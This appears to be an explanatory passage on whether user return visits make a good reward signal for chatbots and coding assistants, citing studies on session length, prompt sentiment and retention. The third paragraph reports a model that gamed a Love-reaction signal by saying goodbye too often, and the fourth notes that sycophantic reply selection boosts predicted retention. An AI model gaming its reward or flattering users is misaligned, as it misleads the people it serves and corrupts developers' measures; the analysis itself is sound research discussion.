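Evidence from real products suggests that return visits aren't fully separate from engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) found that Pinterest users came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. Longer sessions may have been more useful, but keen users might also both stay longer and return sooner.

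Returns are also hard to attribute to particular answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.15 between the sentiment of developers' prompts and whether they returned to a coding tool. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as a training signal partly because these correlated strongly with users still being active 8 to 14 days after starting. But the model they trained to earn those reactions learned to say goodbye too often, so a signal that predicts returning can still be a bad training target.

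In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, choosing replies by their predicted effect on whether users return raised predicted retention only about half as much as choosing them by the combination of 26 signals. Choosing replies that users would agree with raised it 95 percent as much as the combination did, so retention alone would hardly distinguish a sycophantic chatbot from one trained on the broader combination. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on the combination raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points.

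Programmers may return to a coding assistant because its last fix failed, or stay away because it taught them to solve the problem themselves, so it is unclear whether a return visit should count for or against the assistant. Before using return visits as a reward, the assistant's developer could ask a small sample of users who returned and users who didn't whether they would want the same kind of help again.
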